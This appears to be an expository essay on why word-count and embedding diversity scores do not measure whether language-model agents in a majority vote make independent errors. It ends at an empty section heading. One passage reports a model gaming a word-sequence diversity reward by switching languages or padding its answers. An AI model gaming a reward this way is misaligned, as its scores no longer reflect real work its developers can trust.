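# Why text diversity scores do not measure independent errors among language-model agents

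## Varied wording, different answers and independent errors

A large language model generates text piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Developers use this by asking the question several times, or asking several models, and taking a vote among the responses. Each run of a model, with its own prompt, persona, sampling settings or tools, is an agent. Several agents may run on the same trained model, called their base model.

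Developers who do this want the agents to make different mistakes, and they often check by scoring how varied the agents' texts are. Two common scores, distinct-n and self-BLEU, count repeated word sequences. Two others, embedding dispersion and the Vendi score, use a measure of how similar any two texts are. Whether developers can learn anything about the agents' mistakes from such scores depends on what "different" means, and it can mean at least four things.

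### What a vote needs

The simplest vote returns whichever answer the most agents gave. When the agents are repeated samples from one model, researchers call the method self-consistency. In an early result reported in the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test with one chain of reasoning per problem, and 74.4% when forty chains voted. Choi, Zhu and Li later found smaller gains in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They ran five agents on seven benchmarks, and voting raised average accuracy from 0.72 to 0.77 with one small model and from 0.62 to 0.72 with another. Voting alone produced most of the improvement that earlier researchers had credited to debate between agents.

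Those averages combine very different results. Voting raised the accuracy of agents built on the first model from 0.81 to 0.99 on arithmetic, but only from 0.787 to 0.794 on professional medicine. This would fit a model that makes random arithmetic errors but repeats the same medical misconceptions on every run, though accuracy figures alone are not enough to establish that.

The case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a question with two possible answers and voters who are each right with probability p, independently of one another. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a quantitative version. If p is above one half, a majority of n voters (n odd) is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). For 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, this lower bound is about 87%, and the actual probability is closer to 98%. If p is below one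 half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With more than two possible answers the threshold is lower, because the right answer only has to be the most common one. Agents that are each right 30% of the time can still choose the right answer by voting if their wrong answers are spread across enough alternatives.

How much a majority vote improves accuracy depends on how its members' errors overlap. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared three imaginary teams of seven classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. Every classifier labels 60 of 100 items correctly. If the seven err independently, a majority vote gets about 71 items right on average. If they are identical, they all miss the same 40 items, and the vote gets 60 right, the same as one member alone. In the third team, the errors are spread out so that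 members miss different items. In an ideal version of that team, four members are right on each of 80 items and five on each of the other 20. The vote is then right on all 100 items, although the members' correct labels still total 420, as in the other teams.

The accuracy of a vote depends on how the agents' errors are distributed as well as on each agent's accuracy, and the worst case is when the agents settle on one wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, explains that a vote can discard wrong answers if they are spread over many values, but selects a wrong answer if they concentrate on one. Taking more samples does not help in the second case. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes hard problems on which a model's most likely answer is wrong and a vote over 64 samples does worse than a single sample.

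### One question, two sets of agents

A puzzle from Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, helps separate the meanings of "different". Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat is a dollar more expensive than the ball. The puzzle asks for the price of the ball. The right answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. Ten cents comes to mind first, and Frederick reports that most wrong answers were ten cents. Nearly everyone who avoided that answer got the problem right.

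Now suppose two sets of three agents answer the puzzle.

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | "The ball costs ten cents" | "Simple subtraction leaves 10¢" | "I get $0.10" |
| Set B | "The ball costs ten cents" | "The ball costs five cents" | "The ball costs twenty cents" |

A response's conclusion is its final answer, apart from its phrasing and reasoning. Set A words one conclusion in three ways, so it has surface diversity, which is variation in wording, format, tone and length. The responses in Set B are identical except for a swapped number, but that number gives them three different conclusions, so the set has answer diversity. Set A gets a higher diversity score than Set B on measures that count repeated word sequences.

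Correctness is separate from variety in wording or answers. The agents in Set A all give the same wrong answer, so their vote is wrong. Set B's vote is a three-way tie with one right answer, so a random draw would settle it correctly one time in three. Agents can also disagree and both be wrong, as the first and third agents in Set B are. For a vote, this is better than two agents backing the same wrong number, but a record that only marks answers right or wrong does not distinguish the two cases. For this reason, *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses one effective count for the variety of answers and another for right-or-wrong votes.

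Anyone with the three responses and the correct answer can compare the wording and conclusions and check which conclusions are correct, but can't tell whether the agents' errors coincide over many questions. The agents in Set A would give the same responses to the bat-and-ball puzzle whether they always miss the same questions or share only this error and otherwise fail on separate questions. The agents in Set B disagree about the ball's price, but they might still go wrong together on the next fifty questions.

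Error correlation between agents cannot be estimated from a single question, however many agents answer it, because the estimate has to compare their results over many questions. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, made up to sixteen attempts at each of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and estimated the error correlation separately for each problem, using that problem's success rate as the accuracy. All nineteen estimates were negative, and Nitarach concluded that varied prompts had no correlation left to remove. But the estimator could not have given any other result. If v of N attempts are right, it takes the share of pairs in which both are right, v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)), subtracts (v/N)², and divides by (v/N)(1 − v/N). Everything involving v cancels, leaving −1/(N − 1), so the result depends only on the number of attempts and gives no information about how the errors relate.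 It is −0.5 for three attempts, −0.143 for eight and −0.067 for sixteen, and these are among the values Nitarach reports.

### Counting shared errors for a pair

With many questions and an answer key, the comparison becomes a matter of counting. Kuncheva and Whitaker sort the items into a two-by-two table according to which member of a pair got each one right. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, uses the same table for language models:

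| | Second agent right | Second agent wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First agent right | a | b |
| First agent wrong | c | d |

The error correlation of the pair, written φ, is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros. It is 0 when the agents fail together as often as expected by chance, 1 when they fail on exactly the same questions, and negative when they fail together less often than chance. It is undefined if either agent gets every question right or every question wrong, because the denominator is then zero.

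The double fault, a simpler measure, is the share of questions that both agents get wrong (d divided by the total number of questions). The example below compares the two measures for two agents that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| How the errors fall | a | b | c | d | φ | Double fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 200 | 400 | 400 | 0 | −0.67 | 0 |
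| Independently | 360 | 240 | 240 | 160 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Partly together | 432 | 168 | 168 | 232 | 0.30 | 0.232 |
| Always together | 600 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 1 | 0.40 |

φ and double fault rise together when accuracy is held fixed, but they can diverge when it varies. Suppose two agents each answer 900 questions correctly and miss the same 100. Their φ is 1, the maximum, yet their double fault is only 0.10, lower than that of the independent pair in the table. By an identity Kim gives, one minus the pair's mean accuracy equals the double fault plus half the share of questions on which exactly one agent is right. More accurate agents therefore tend to have a lower double fault even if their errors are no more independent. In teams of three drawn from thirty models, Kim found a rank correlation of −0.88 between double fault and mean accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro.

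Even when agents err independently, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best agent if some agents are weaker than others. For example, if one agent is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 79% of the time. Real teams often have this problem, in addition to any errors they share. Three-model votes beat their strongest member in just under 10% of Kim's teams on MMLU-Pro, and in fewer than 5% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

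### The effective number of votes

To describe a whole group, average φ over every pair of agents and call the result ρ. Then ask how many independent voters would behave like the correlated ones. On each question, some share of the N agents is right. If each agent has accuracy p, that share averages p whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlation changes how widely the share swings from question to question. Independent voters partly cancel one another out, and the variance of the share is p(1 − p)/N. Correlated voters swing together, and the variance grows to

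p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N.

Aksu sets this equal to the variance for n independent voters, p(1 − p)/n, and solves for n. The result is the effective number of votes:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.3, the denominator for eight agents is 1 + 7 × 0.3 = 3.1, so they count as 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent votes. Doubling the group to sixteen raises the figure only to 2.9, and adding more agents can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Even with ρ = 0.1, the limit is ten independent votes.

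*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* turns an effective number of votes into a rough forecast of accuracy by treating the vote share as normally distributed. If each agent is right 60% of the time, eight independent votes give an accuracy of about 72%, and 2.6 votes give about 63%. Measured effective numbers can be much lower. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports three language-model calls for trading signals with a ρ of 0.96, equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, while independent calls of the same accuracy would have reached 64.9%. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) puts a panel of nine models at about 2.2 votes. Agents also lose independence when they read one another's answers before voting. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that three debating agents end up close to a single independent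 opinion.

The effective number matches only the spread of the vote share, so it does not determine how often the vote is right. Aksu proves that as a group of equally capable agents grows, its majority fails on exactly those questions where each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. Consider two large groups, both with an accuracy of 60% and a ρ of 0.1. In the first, agents are right 54% of the time on most questions and always right on the remaining 13%. They are more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough vote gets everything right. In the second, agents are right 72% of the time on five questions in eight and 40% of the time on the other three. A large vote fails on those three, so its accuracy approaches 62.5%. The formula gives both groups the same ceiling of ten votes. The effective number is a good warning that extra agents are adding little, but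 it is a poor substitute for checking the vote against an answer key.

### Why developers score the text instead

Most deployed systems have no answer key, because developers who knew the right answers would not need the agents. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests panels of models as judges, points out the same problem with assembling a panel whose errors do not overlap. Doing so requires knowing which items each model gets wrong, and nobody knows this at deployment. Developers can estimate φ on a benchmark beforehand, but this requires many labelled questions, and the correlation may differ on the questions users later ask.

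A text score needs only the responses, takes little compute, and can be calculated for a single question whose correct answer is not yet known. Distinct-n and self-BLEU only require counting words. To compare texts that share few words, developers first turn each text into an embedding.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a neural network assigns to a text. The numbers are the coordinates of a point, and training places texts the network treats as similar close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the arrows from the origin to the two points. It equals the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. In two dimensions, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0 because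 their arrows are at right angles. Arrows pointing in opposite directions have a similarity of −1. Only direction counts, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a similarity of 1.

An aggregation method can use embeddings directly. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) uses the agents' final answers and the geometry of their embedded reasoning to choose among repeated samples without labels. More often, researchers use embeddings to compute a diversity score. Embedding dispersion is usually one minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of texts, and the Vendi score can be computed from the same similarities.

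## How distinct-n and self-BLEU count word sequences

Distinct-n and self-BLEU predate the practice of asking several language-model agents the same question. Researchers devised both to detect when text generators kept producing the same sentence on tasks that had no right or wrong replies.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced distinct-n while working on a fault of early neural chatbots, which gave safe, empty replies to almost anything. On film dialogue, "I don't know" and three other stock phrases made up 32% of their baseline system's replies. To measure progress, they counted the different words and the different two-word sequences in all the replies together, and divided each count by the total number of words. Most later researchers divide by the number of sequences of the same length:

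distinct-n = (number of different n-word sequences in the set) / (total number of n-word sequences in the set).

A distinct-n value of 1 means that no sequence occurs twice. The measure is still in use. For example, *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) uses distinct-1 to measure variety among a model's solutions to reasoning problems.

Li and colleagues had already noticed that adding a standard technique for reducing overlap between candidate replies made the wording more varied but not the meaning. Their example is the pair "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue".

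Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) introduced self-BLEU in *Texygen*, a software platform for comparing text generators. They wanted to detect mode collapse, in which a generator ends up producing one sentence or a small set of near copies. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how much of a translation also occurs in reference translations written by people. Zhu and colleagues scored each generated sentence using all the others as its references, then averaged the scores.

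For one text, let p₁ be the share of its words that also occur in at least one of the other texts, p₂ the same share for two-word sequences, and so on. (A sequence that occurs twice in the text counts twice only if some other text also contains it twice.) With sequences of up to N words,

BLEU-N = B × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N).

The factor B is a penalty for short texts. If the text has c words and the reference closest to it in length has r, B is 1 when c is at least r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Self-BLEU averages BLEU over the whole set, and a low value means little overlap between the texts. In Zhu and colleagues' trial on image captions, self-BLEU with sequences of up to five words was 0.41 for an ordinary language model and 0.78 for LeakGAN, one of the generators they judged most collapsed.

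A high self-BLEU is good evidence that a generator repeats itself. But developers who score groups of agents infer from low overlap that the agents differ in some way that matters for the answer, which neither the paper that introduced distinct-n nor the one that introduced self-BLEU tested.

### Scoring the bat-and-ball answers

Set A's replies were "The ball costs ten cents", "Simple subtraction leaves 10¢" and "I get $0.10". Set B's replies were "The ball costs ten cents", "The ball costs five cents" and "The ball costs twenty cents". The scoring splits each reply at the spaces and ignores capital letters.

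Set A has 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 words, all different. It has 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 two-word sequences, also all different. No reply shares a word with another, so every p is zero, which makes self-BLEU zero.

Set B has 15 words but only seven different ones: the, ball, costs, cents and the three numbers. Each reply has four two-word sequences. "The ball" and "ball costs" appear in every reply, while the two sequences containing the number appear in only one, so there are 2 + 3 × 2 = 8 different sequences out of 12. For self-BLEU, four of the five words in each reply and two of its four two-word sequences also appear in the other replies. The replies are equally long, so the brevity penalty B is 1 and the score is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63.

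| | Different conclusions | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 | Self-BLEU, up to two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 1 | 12/12 = 1.00 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 0 |
| Set B | 3 | 7/15 = 0.47 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 0.63 |

Set A, which has a single conclusion, gets the best possible score in every column. With Li and colleagues' original denominator, distinct-2 is 0.75 for Set A and 0.53 for Set B, so Set A still scores higher.

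With longer sequences, Set B can score as equally diverse to Set A, but no choice of n makes it score as more diverse. Every four-word sequence in Set B contains the number, so none repeats, and distinct-4 is 1.0 for both sets. Self-BLEU up to four words is zero for both, because p₄ is zero and makes the product zero (some software substitutes a small positive number).

These replies are unusually short, and the number is a large part of each. In longer replies, the conclusion has very little effect on the count. Suppose three agents each write 300 words and give the same one-word answer once, near the end. Together they produce 3 × 299 = 897 two-word sequences, and each answer belongs to two of them. Changing two of the answers so that all three differ can change distinct-2 by at most 4/897, or 0.0045. Rewording one twenty-word opening sentence could change it about five times as much. Agents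 that reach different answers often reason differently too, so word counts have some indirect connection with conclusions.

### Length, format and choice of words

Li and colleagues divided by the number of words so that long replies would not look more diverse just because they contain more words. The division overcorrects because common words such as "the" and "is" recur, so a text's total word count grows faster than its count of different words. Psychologists had met this problem long before, when they used the same ratio on children's speech. In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) drew sets of 2,000 artificial sentences from one fixed distribution of words and changed only the sentence length. Distinct-1 fell sharply as the sentences got longer.

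Their remedy, the expectation-adjusted distinct score, divides the number of different words D by the number one would expect from a text of that length if every word in the vocabulary were equally likely. With a vocabulary of V words and a text of C words, any given word fails to appear with probability ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the score is

D / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C]).

Liu and colleagues compared the original and adjusted scores with human ratings of ten methods for generating dialogue. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with the ratings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) from 0.42 to 0.62 on a collection of everyday conversations, but only from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Ten methods is a small sample, and they also report that the adjusted score still fell for longer texts on Twitter data.

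The adjustment changes the score very little for a handful of agents. For ten replies of 300 words, with the 30,522-entry vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used, the formula divides by about 2,857 instead of 3,000, which raises the score by 5%. Real English repeats common words far sooner than a uniform random draw from that vocabulary would, so most of the length effect remains. For sequences of n words, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) raises the vocabulary size to the nth power. That gives over 900 million for two-word sequences, so the correction is negligible for a few thousand words.

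Response length can affect these scores more than the changes developers are trying to measure. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) gave two models 100 creative-writing tasks, with and without instructions to answer as a particular character, or persona. One of their measures is the sum of distinct-1 to distinct-4, with a maximum of 4. For DeepSeek-V3, detailed personas raised it from 3.15 to 3.26, while a word limit without a persona raised it to 3.32. For Llama-3.3-70B, personas lowered it from 2.87 to 2.84, while the word limit raised it to 3.08. Detailed personas scored barely higher than job titles alone. A developer who saw only the scores might attribute an increase to personas when it came from shorter replies.

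Self-BLEU depends less on length. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, Shaib and colleagues (2024) scored six models' summaries of news articles and found that measures based on the ratio of different words to all words correlated highly with length, and self-BLEU only weakly. But BLEU's penalty for short texts can give overlapping replies a low score. If one agent writes "ten cents" and another writes "The ball costs ten cents", everything in the first reply occurs in the second, but the penalty cuts the first reply's BLEU from 1 to exp(1 − 5/2), or 0.22. The longer reply scores 0.32, so self-BLEU, the average of the two, is only 0.27.

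Shaib and colleagues advise against comparing scores when lengths differ, and suggest cutting all texts to the length of the shortest as a crude fix. If agents reason first and answer last, this would remove many of their conclusions. The amount of text measured can also reverse a result. In *Richness Is Not Evenness*, Srivastava (2026) retrained the small language model GPT-2 on its own output for nine rounds. The share of different words within stretches of 100 words rose from 0.75 to 0.84, but the number of different words over whole texts trimmed to equal length fell by 43%.

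Formatting affects these scores because they depend on how the software splits text into words. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) splits texts at the spaces, as in the example above. With no other processing, the replies "ten cents", "Ten cents." and "TEN CENTS" contain six different words out of six, so distinct-1 is 1.0. Ignoring capitalization and punctuation lowers it to 2/6. Splitting the text into the model's own word pieces, as *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) does for self-BLEU, gives different scores again. The handling of duplicates also affects the scores. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models* discards identical texts before scoring. If nine of ten agents returned the same sentence, this step would leave two texts, which might share no words.

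Synonyms make texts look more diverse on both measures, because "cheap" and "inexpensive" count as different words. Language models may be especially prone to this variation. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that model-written texts spread word choice over larger groups of synonyms than human texts do.

### Tevet and Berant's two tests

Sampling temperature also affects these scores. It controls how often a model picks a less likely next word, and developers often raise it to get more varied responses. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, used it in the first of two tests that remain the main early evidence on what these scores measure. They varied one known source of diversity and used rank correlation to check how closely each score followed it.

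Both tests covered three writing tasks: ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt. In the temperature test, language models wrote sets of ten responses at 100 temperatures between 0.2 and 1.2. Low temperatures produced a lot of repetition. For a story about a fire next door, four of the five endings shown for temperature 0.25 were "It was a fire." At 1.1, the endings were more varied, but some didn't make sense.

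In the content test, human workers each wrote five responses to a prompt, as different as possible in content and structure, then picked one and rephrased it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one worker wrote "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and three other ways of saying nothing happened. Each task had 100 sets of each kind, and a good measure of content diversity should score the different responses higher than the rephrasings.

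Tevet and Berant averaged distinct-n over sequences of one to five words. They didn't test self-BLEU, but they tested a similar score that compares the word-sequence counts of each pair of texts. Three other scores measured the similarity of two texts with neural networks. Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5. The table gives the correlations for stories, replies and prompts, in that order.

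| Score | Temperature | Content | Content, wording neutralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 0.76, 0.89, 0.91 | 0.57, 0.34, 0.33 | 0.04, −0.01, 0.12 |
| Overlap of word-sequence counts | 0.71, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.56, 0.33, 0.36 | 0.05, 0.04, 0.28 |
| BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | 0.69, 0.87, 0.88 | 0.59, 0.49, 0.40 | 0.37, 0.34, 0.38 |
| BERT-STS (trained on human similarity ratings) | 0.64, 0.81, 0.84 | 0.60, 0.46, 0.65 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.72 |
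| Sentence-BERT (compares sentence embeddings) | 0.65, 0.80, 0.74 | 0.77, 0.59, 0.68 | 0.68, 0.60, 0.75 |
| Human raters | 0.69, 0.81, 0.79 | 0.85, 0.63, 0.78 | 0.78, 0.70, 0.84 |

Distinct-n correlated with temperature more strongly than human ratings did, but much less strongly with content. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its meaning. The human ratings are weaker evidence for this than they seem. When raters chose the more diverse of two sets, instead of giving a score out of five, their correlations with temperature rose to between 0.87 and 0.89, about the same as distinct-n's. People could see temperature's effect on the texts, and the coarse rating scale may have hidden this.

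The content result is more reliable, though the lowest correlations may exaggerate how poorly distinct-n performs. Tevet and Berant later collected 2,000 sets per task in the same way, and distinct-n's correlations with content diversity on these sets were 0.53, 0.52 and 0.48. Sentence-BERT's were still clearly higher, at 0.75, 0.68 and 0.80.

Distinct-n does better than zero because people who say different things also tend to use different words. To remove this correlation, Tevet and Berant built a subset in which wording diversity carried no information about content diversity. They sorted all the sets by distinct-n, divided them into groups of 40 with similar values, and drew equal numbers of sets with high and low content diversity from each group. This left 3,000 sets. The last column of the table comes from 200 randomly chosen sets per task from this subset. Distinct-n scores near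 zero there because of how the subset was built, so those figures are not further evidence against it. The other rows show that human raters and Sentence-BERT could still tell five different answers from five rephrasings of one answer when wording diversity gave no clue.

The content test was also easier for word-counting scores than the bat-and-ball example. Its low-diversity sets resemble Set A, with one message in several wordings. It had no counterpart to Set B, in which different answers share a sentence, because Tevet and Berant asked for high wording diversity in every set. None of the three tasks had a correct answer, so the correlations concern variety of content, not the agents' errors.

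### Later tests of word-sequence scores

Newer studies have found the same gap between counting words and comparing meanings, but its size varies greatly with the kind of text. Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, tested twelve diversity scores on sets of sentences that models wrote from a few given words, such as "dog", "walk" and "park". For each pair of sets, they checked whether a score and OpenAI's GPT-4o, used as a judge, rated the same set as more diverse. GPT-4o agreed with trained human annotators about 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

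Self-BLEU with sequences of up to three words agreed with the judge on 48% to 53% of pairs, depending on which model wrote the sentences. Distinct-4 agreed on 62% to 69%, and the embedding-based scores on 72% to 81%. Self-BLEU's overall agreement combines 67% to 74% on sensible sentences with 28% to 40% on sets that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately spoiled by asking for nonsense or shuffling the words. Shuffled words rarely form the same sequence twice, so the spoiled sets scored as highly diverse. The result for sensible sentences is more relevant to agents built on current models, which mostly write fluent text. In a second task, explaining why an absurd statement makes no sense, self-BLEU agreed with the judge 77% of the time, as often as the embedding scores.

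Distinct-4 had a different weakness. When Zhang and colleagues took sets of four separately written sentences and replaced two in each set with paraphrases of a third, average distinct-4 fell only from 93% to 90%. Shuffling all the words raised it to 99.9%.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found a similarly narrow range of scores but a more accurate ranking. The study trained a small Llama model in six ways and counted how many meaningfully different responses each version gave to open-ended prompts. The count ranged from 2.1 to 5.5, while distinct-4 ranged only from 93% to 96%. Distinct-4 still put the six versions in almost the same order as the count did, with one neighbouring pair reversed, so it was informative for comparing versions of one model on prompts with many good answers.

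In the same study, counting word sequences worked less well as a training target. A Qwen model learned competition mathematics from a reward that combined correctness with the share of a response's four-word sequences found in no other response. Its accuracy on a single attempt averaged 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for training on correctness alone and 26.9% for training that rewarded solutions a separate classifier judged to differ in substance. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model often earned the word-sequence reward by switching to another language or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Developers who try many persona prompts and keep the group with the highest distinct-n also select for unusual word sequences, though less strongly, and may end up with the same kind of padding.

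## What embedding dispersion picks up

Word counts rate the three replies in Set A as fully diverse because the replies share no words. An embedding model can place "ten cents" and "10¢" close together. Embedding dispersion measures how spread out the embeddings are across a whole group of responses. Tevet and Berant's content test suggests that rewording affects it less than it affects distinct-n, but dispersion still reflects more than the agents' conclusions. Embeddings can be far apart when agents agree but write differently, and almost identical when agents contradict each other.

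### Computing the score

A developer passes each of N responses through an embedding model and divides each resulting vector by its length. This leaves N vectors of length one, u₁ to u_N, so the cosine similarity of any two needs no further division and can be written as the product uᵢ · uⱼ. The responses form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and

dispersion = 1 − (sum of uᵢ · uⱼ over all pairs) / (N(N − 1)/2).

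Three responses with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a mean similarity of 0.8 and a dispersion of 0.2. Dispersion is zero when all the vectors point in the same direction.

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys 21 embedding-based measures of diversity and reports that this one, which it calls mean pairwise distance, is the most commonly used. Names for these measures are inconsistent. For example, "remote-clique" means the sum of the distances in one paper and their mean in another. The difference matters when groups differ in size. Four agents form six pairs and eight agents form 28, so going from four to eight raises the sum more than fourfold even if the mean distance stays the same.

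The average also doesn't show how the responses are arranged. Suppose six agents have a dispersion of 0.12. All fifteen pairwise similarities might be 0.88. The agents might instead form two groups of three, with identical vectors within each group and a similarity of 0.8 between groups. Or five agents might have identical vectors, each with a similarity of 0.64 to the sixth. These arrangements all get the same score, but if the vectors reflected conclusions, they would be a six-way split, a tie and a five-to-one vote.

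### Why topic dominates

Developers train most embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Training adjusts the network so that matching pairs get a high cosine similarity and mismatched pairs a low one. According to *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), general-purpose models learn mainly from search data and from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In search data, a mismatched passage is usually about something else, so the topic alone is often enough to rule it out. Training on these pairs therefore does much less to make the network encode details that distinguish two passages on the same topic. Inference data include some pairs of contradictory sentences, which train a model to tell such sentences apart, but such pairs are a small part of most models' training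 data.

The tests that developers use to compare embedding models have a similar emphasis. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) describes the scale that human raters use in the standard similarity tests, converted to run from 0 to 1. Two texts on different topics score 0. Texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information score 0.6, and texts that differ only in unimportant details score 0.8. On this scale, two similar solutions with different final answers would score about 0.6, far above two unrelated texts. That is reasonable for a search engine, which should find pages on a subject whatever they conclude, but less useful for telling whether agents agree.

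### Topic, manner and conclusion

A simplified model shows what this means for a group of agents. Treat each response's vector as the sum of three parts: a topic part t, a manner part m and a conclusion part c. Manner covers style, format and the route the reasoning takes. Let T, M and C be the squared lengths of the parts, with T + M + C = 1, and suppose that parts of different kinds are at right angles to one another. Agents answering one question share the same t, so the similarity of agents i and j is T + mᵢ · mⱼ + cᵢ · cⱼ. The dispersion of the group is then

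(M − average of mᵢ · mⱼ) + (C − average of cᵢ · cⱼ).

The first bracket is the spread in manner and the second is the spread in conclusions. The topic adds nothing to the dispersion, but when T is large, both spreads can only be small.

Suppose T is 0.80, M is 0.15 and C is 0.05. A group of agents that share a conclusion but have unrelated manners then gets a dispersion of 0.15, three times the 0.05 of a group that share a manner but reach unrelated conclusions. Persona prompts could produce the first kind of group, since telling one agent to write as a careful logician and another as a blunt engineer may change how they write more than what they conclude.

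Real embeddings don't separate manner from conclusion so neatly. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that style and meaning are hard to separate and may overlap. Manner and conclusion are also related, because an agent that sets up a different equation will often get a different answer. Dispersion can then rise with answer diversity even if the conclusion itself barely changes the vector. How misleading the score is therefore depends on how large M and C are in practice and whether they vary together.

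### When agreeing texts spread apart

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* retells a brief quarrel between bus passengers in dozens of styles, which makes it convenient for testing how style affects embedding dispersion. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) used 73 of its versions, along with 73 very short news items by Félix Fénéon that cover many topics in one ironic style. GPT-4o rewrote each Queneau text in Fénéon's style and each Fénéon item in one of Queneau's styles. The originals and rewrites together provided 73 texts for each combination of fixed or varied topic and fixed or varied style, in both French and English, for a total of 584 texts.

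Icard and colleagues embedded the texts with twelve models and used UMAP to reduce the vectors to two dimensions. They then measured the average distance of the texts in each set from the set's centre. The table shows how many of the twelve models gave the more varied set a larger average distance.

| What varied in only one of the two sets | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Topic (both sets in many styles) | 11 | 12 |
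| Topic (both sets in one style) | 12 | 11 |
| Style (both sets on many topics) | 12 | 12 |
| Style (both sets on one topic) | 8 | 5 |

The last row is the closest to agents answering one question, and its results are mixed. With six of the twelve models, the English texts in many styles were significantly *less* spread out than those in one style. Icard and colleagues suggest that translation had weakened the stylistic features the models respond to. Length may also have contributed, because the English prompt limited the rewritten Queneau texts to fewer than 30 words and the French prompt did not. UMAP is designed to keep neighbouring points together but distorts longer distances, so the results don't show how much a dispersion score based on cosines would change.

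*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) reports a larger experiment that controlled the topic more carefully. It started from 96 accounts of the same Paris bus journey, all written by Stéphane Tufféry. Three language models rewrote each account in the styles of Proust, Céline and Yourcenar, giving 864 new texts. A classifier trained on the novelists' own prose identified the intended author for 66% of these, twice the rate expected from guessing, so the imitations differed in style. The study then embedded all the texts with thirteen models and compared differences in the spread of the embeddings with differences in measurable features of style.

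For the rewritten texts, the main correlations were between about 0.11 and 0.18. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation, and the study calls the sensitivity "moderate-to-weak". The strongest correlations were mostly with how often a text names people and places, which is arguably as much content as style. Still, each correlation concerns only one feature, and a persona prompt may change many at once.

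Rivera Soto and colleagues used STEB, a benchmark of 96 datasets, to test how well embeddings capture style. One task is to detect whether two texts match in style, which usually means they have the same author. The score is the probability that a matching pair gets a higher similarity than a non-matching pair, so guessing would give 0.5. On fixed lists of pairs, the general-purpose models all-mpnet-base-v2 and E5-large-v2 scored about 0.64 and 0.65, and the best model trained specifically on style scored 0.73. The newer Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which ranks near the top of general benchmarks, scored only 0.53. These scores may partly reflect topic rather than style, because authors tend to return to the same subjects.

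Another STEB task requires a model to match texts by style when one of the candidates shares the topic but not the style. These three general-purpose models succeeded in only 15% to 23% of cases, compared with 44% for the best style model. Topic clearly outweighs style when both vary. But agents answering one question share the topic, so even a weak style signal could account for much of the remaining spread. Qwen3-Embedding-8B's low scores suggest that the effect will be smaller with some embedding models than with others.

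### When opposed conclusions lie close together

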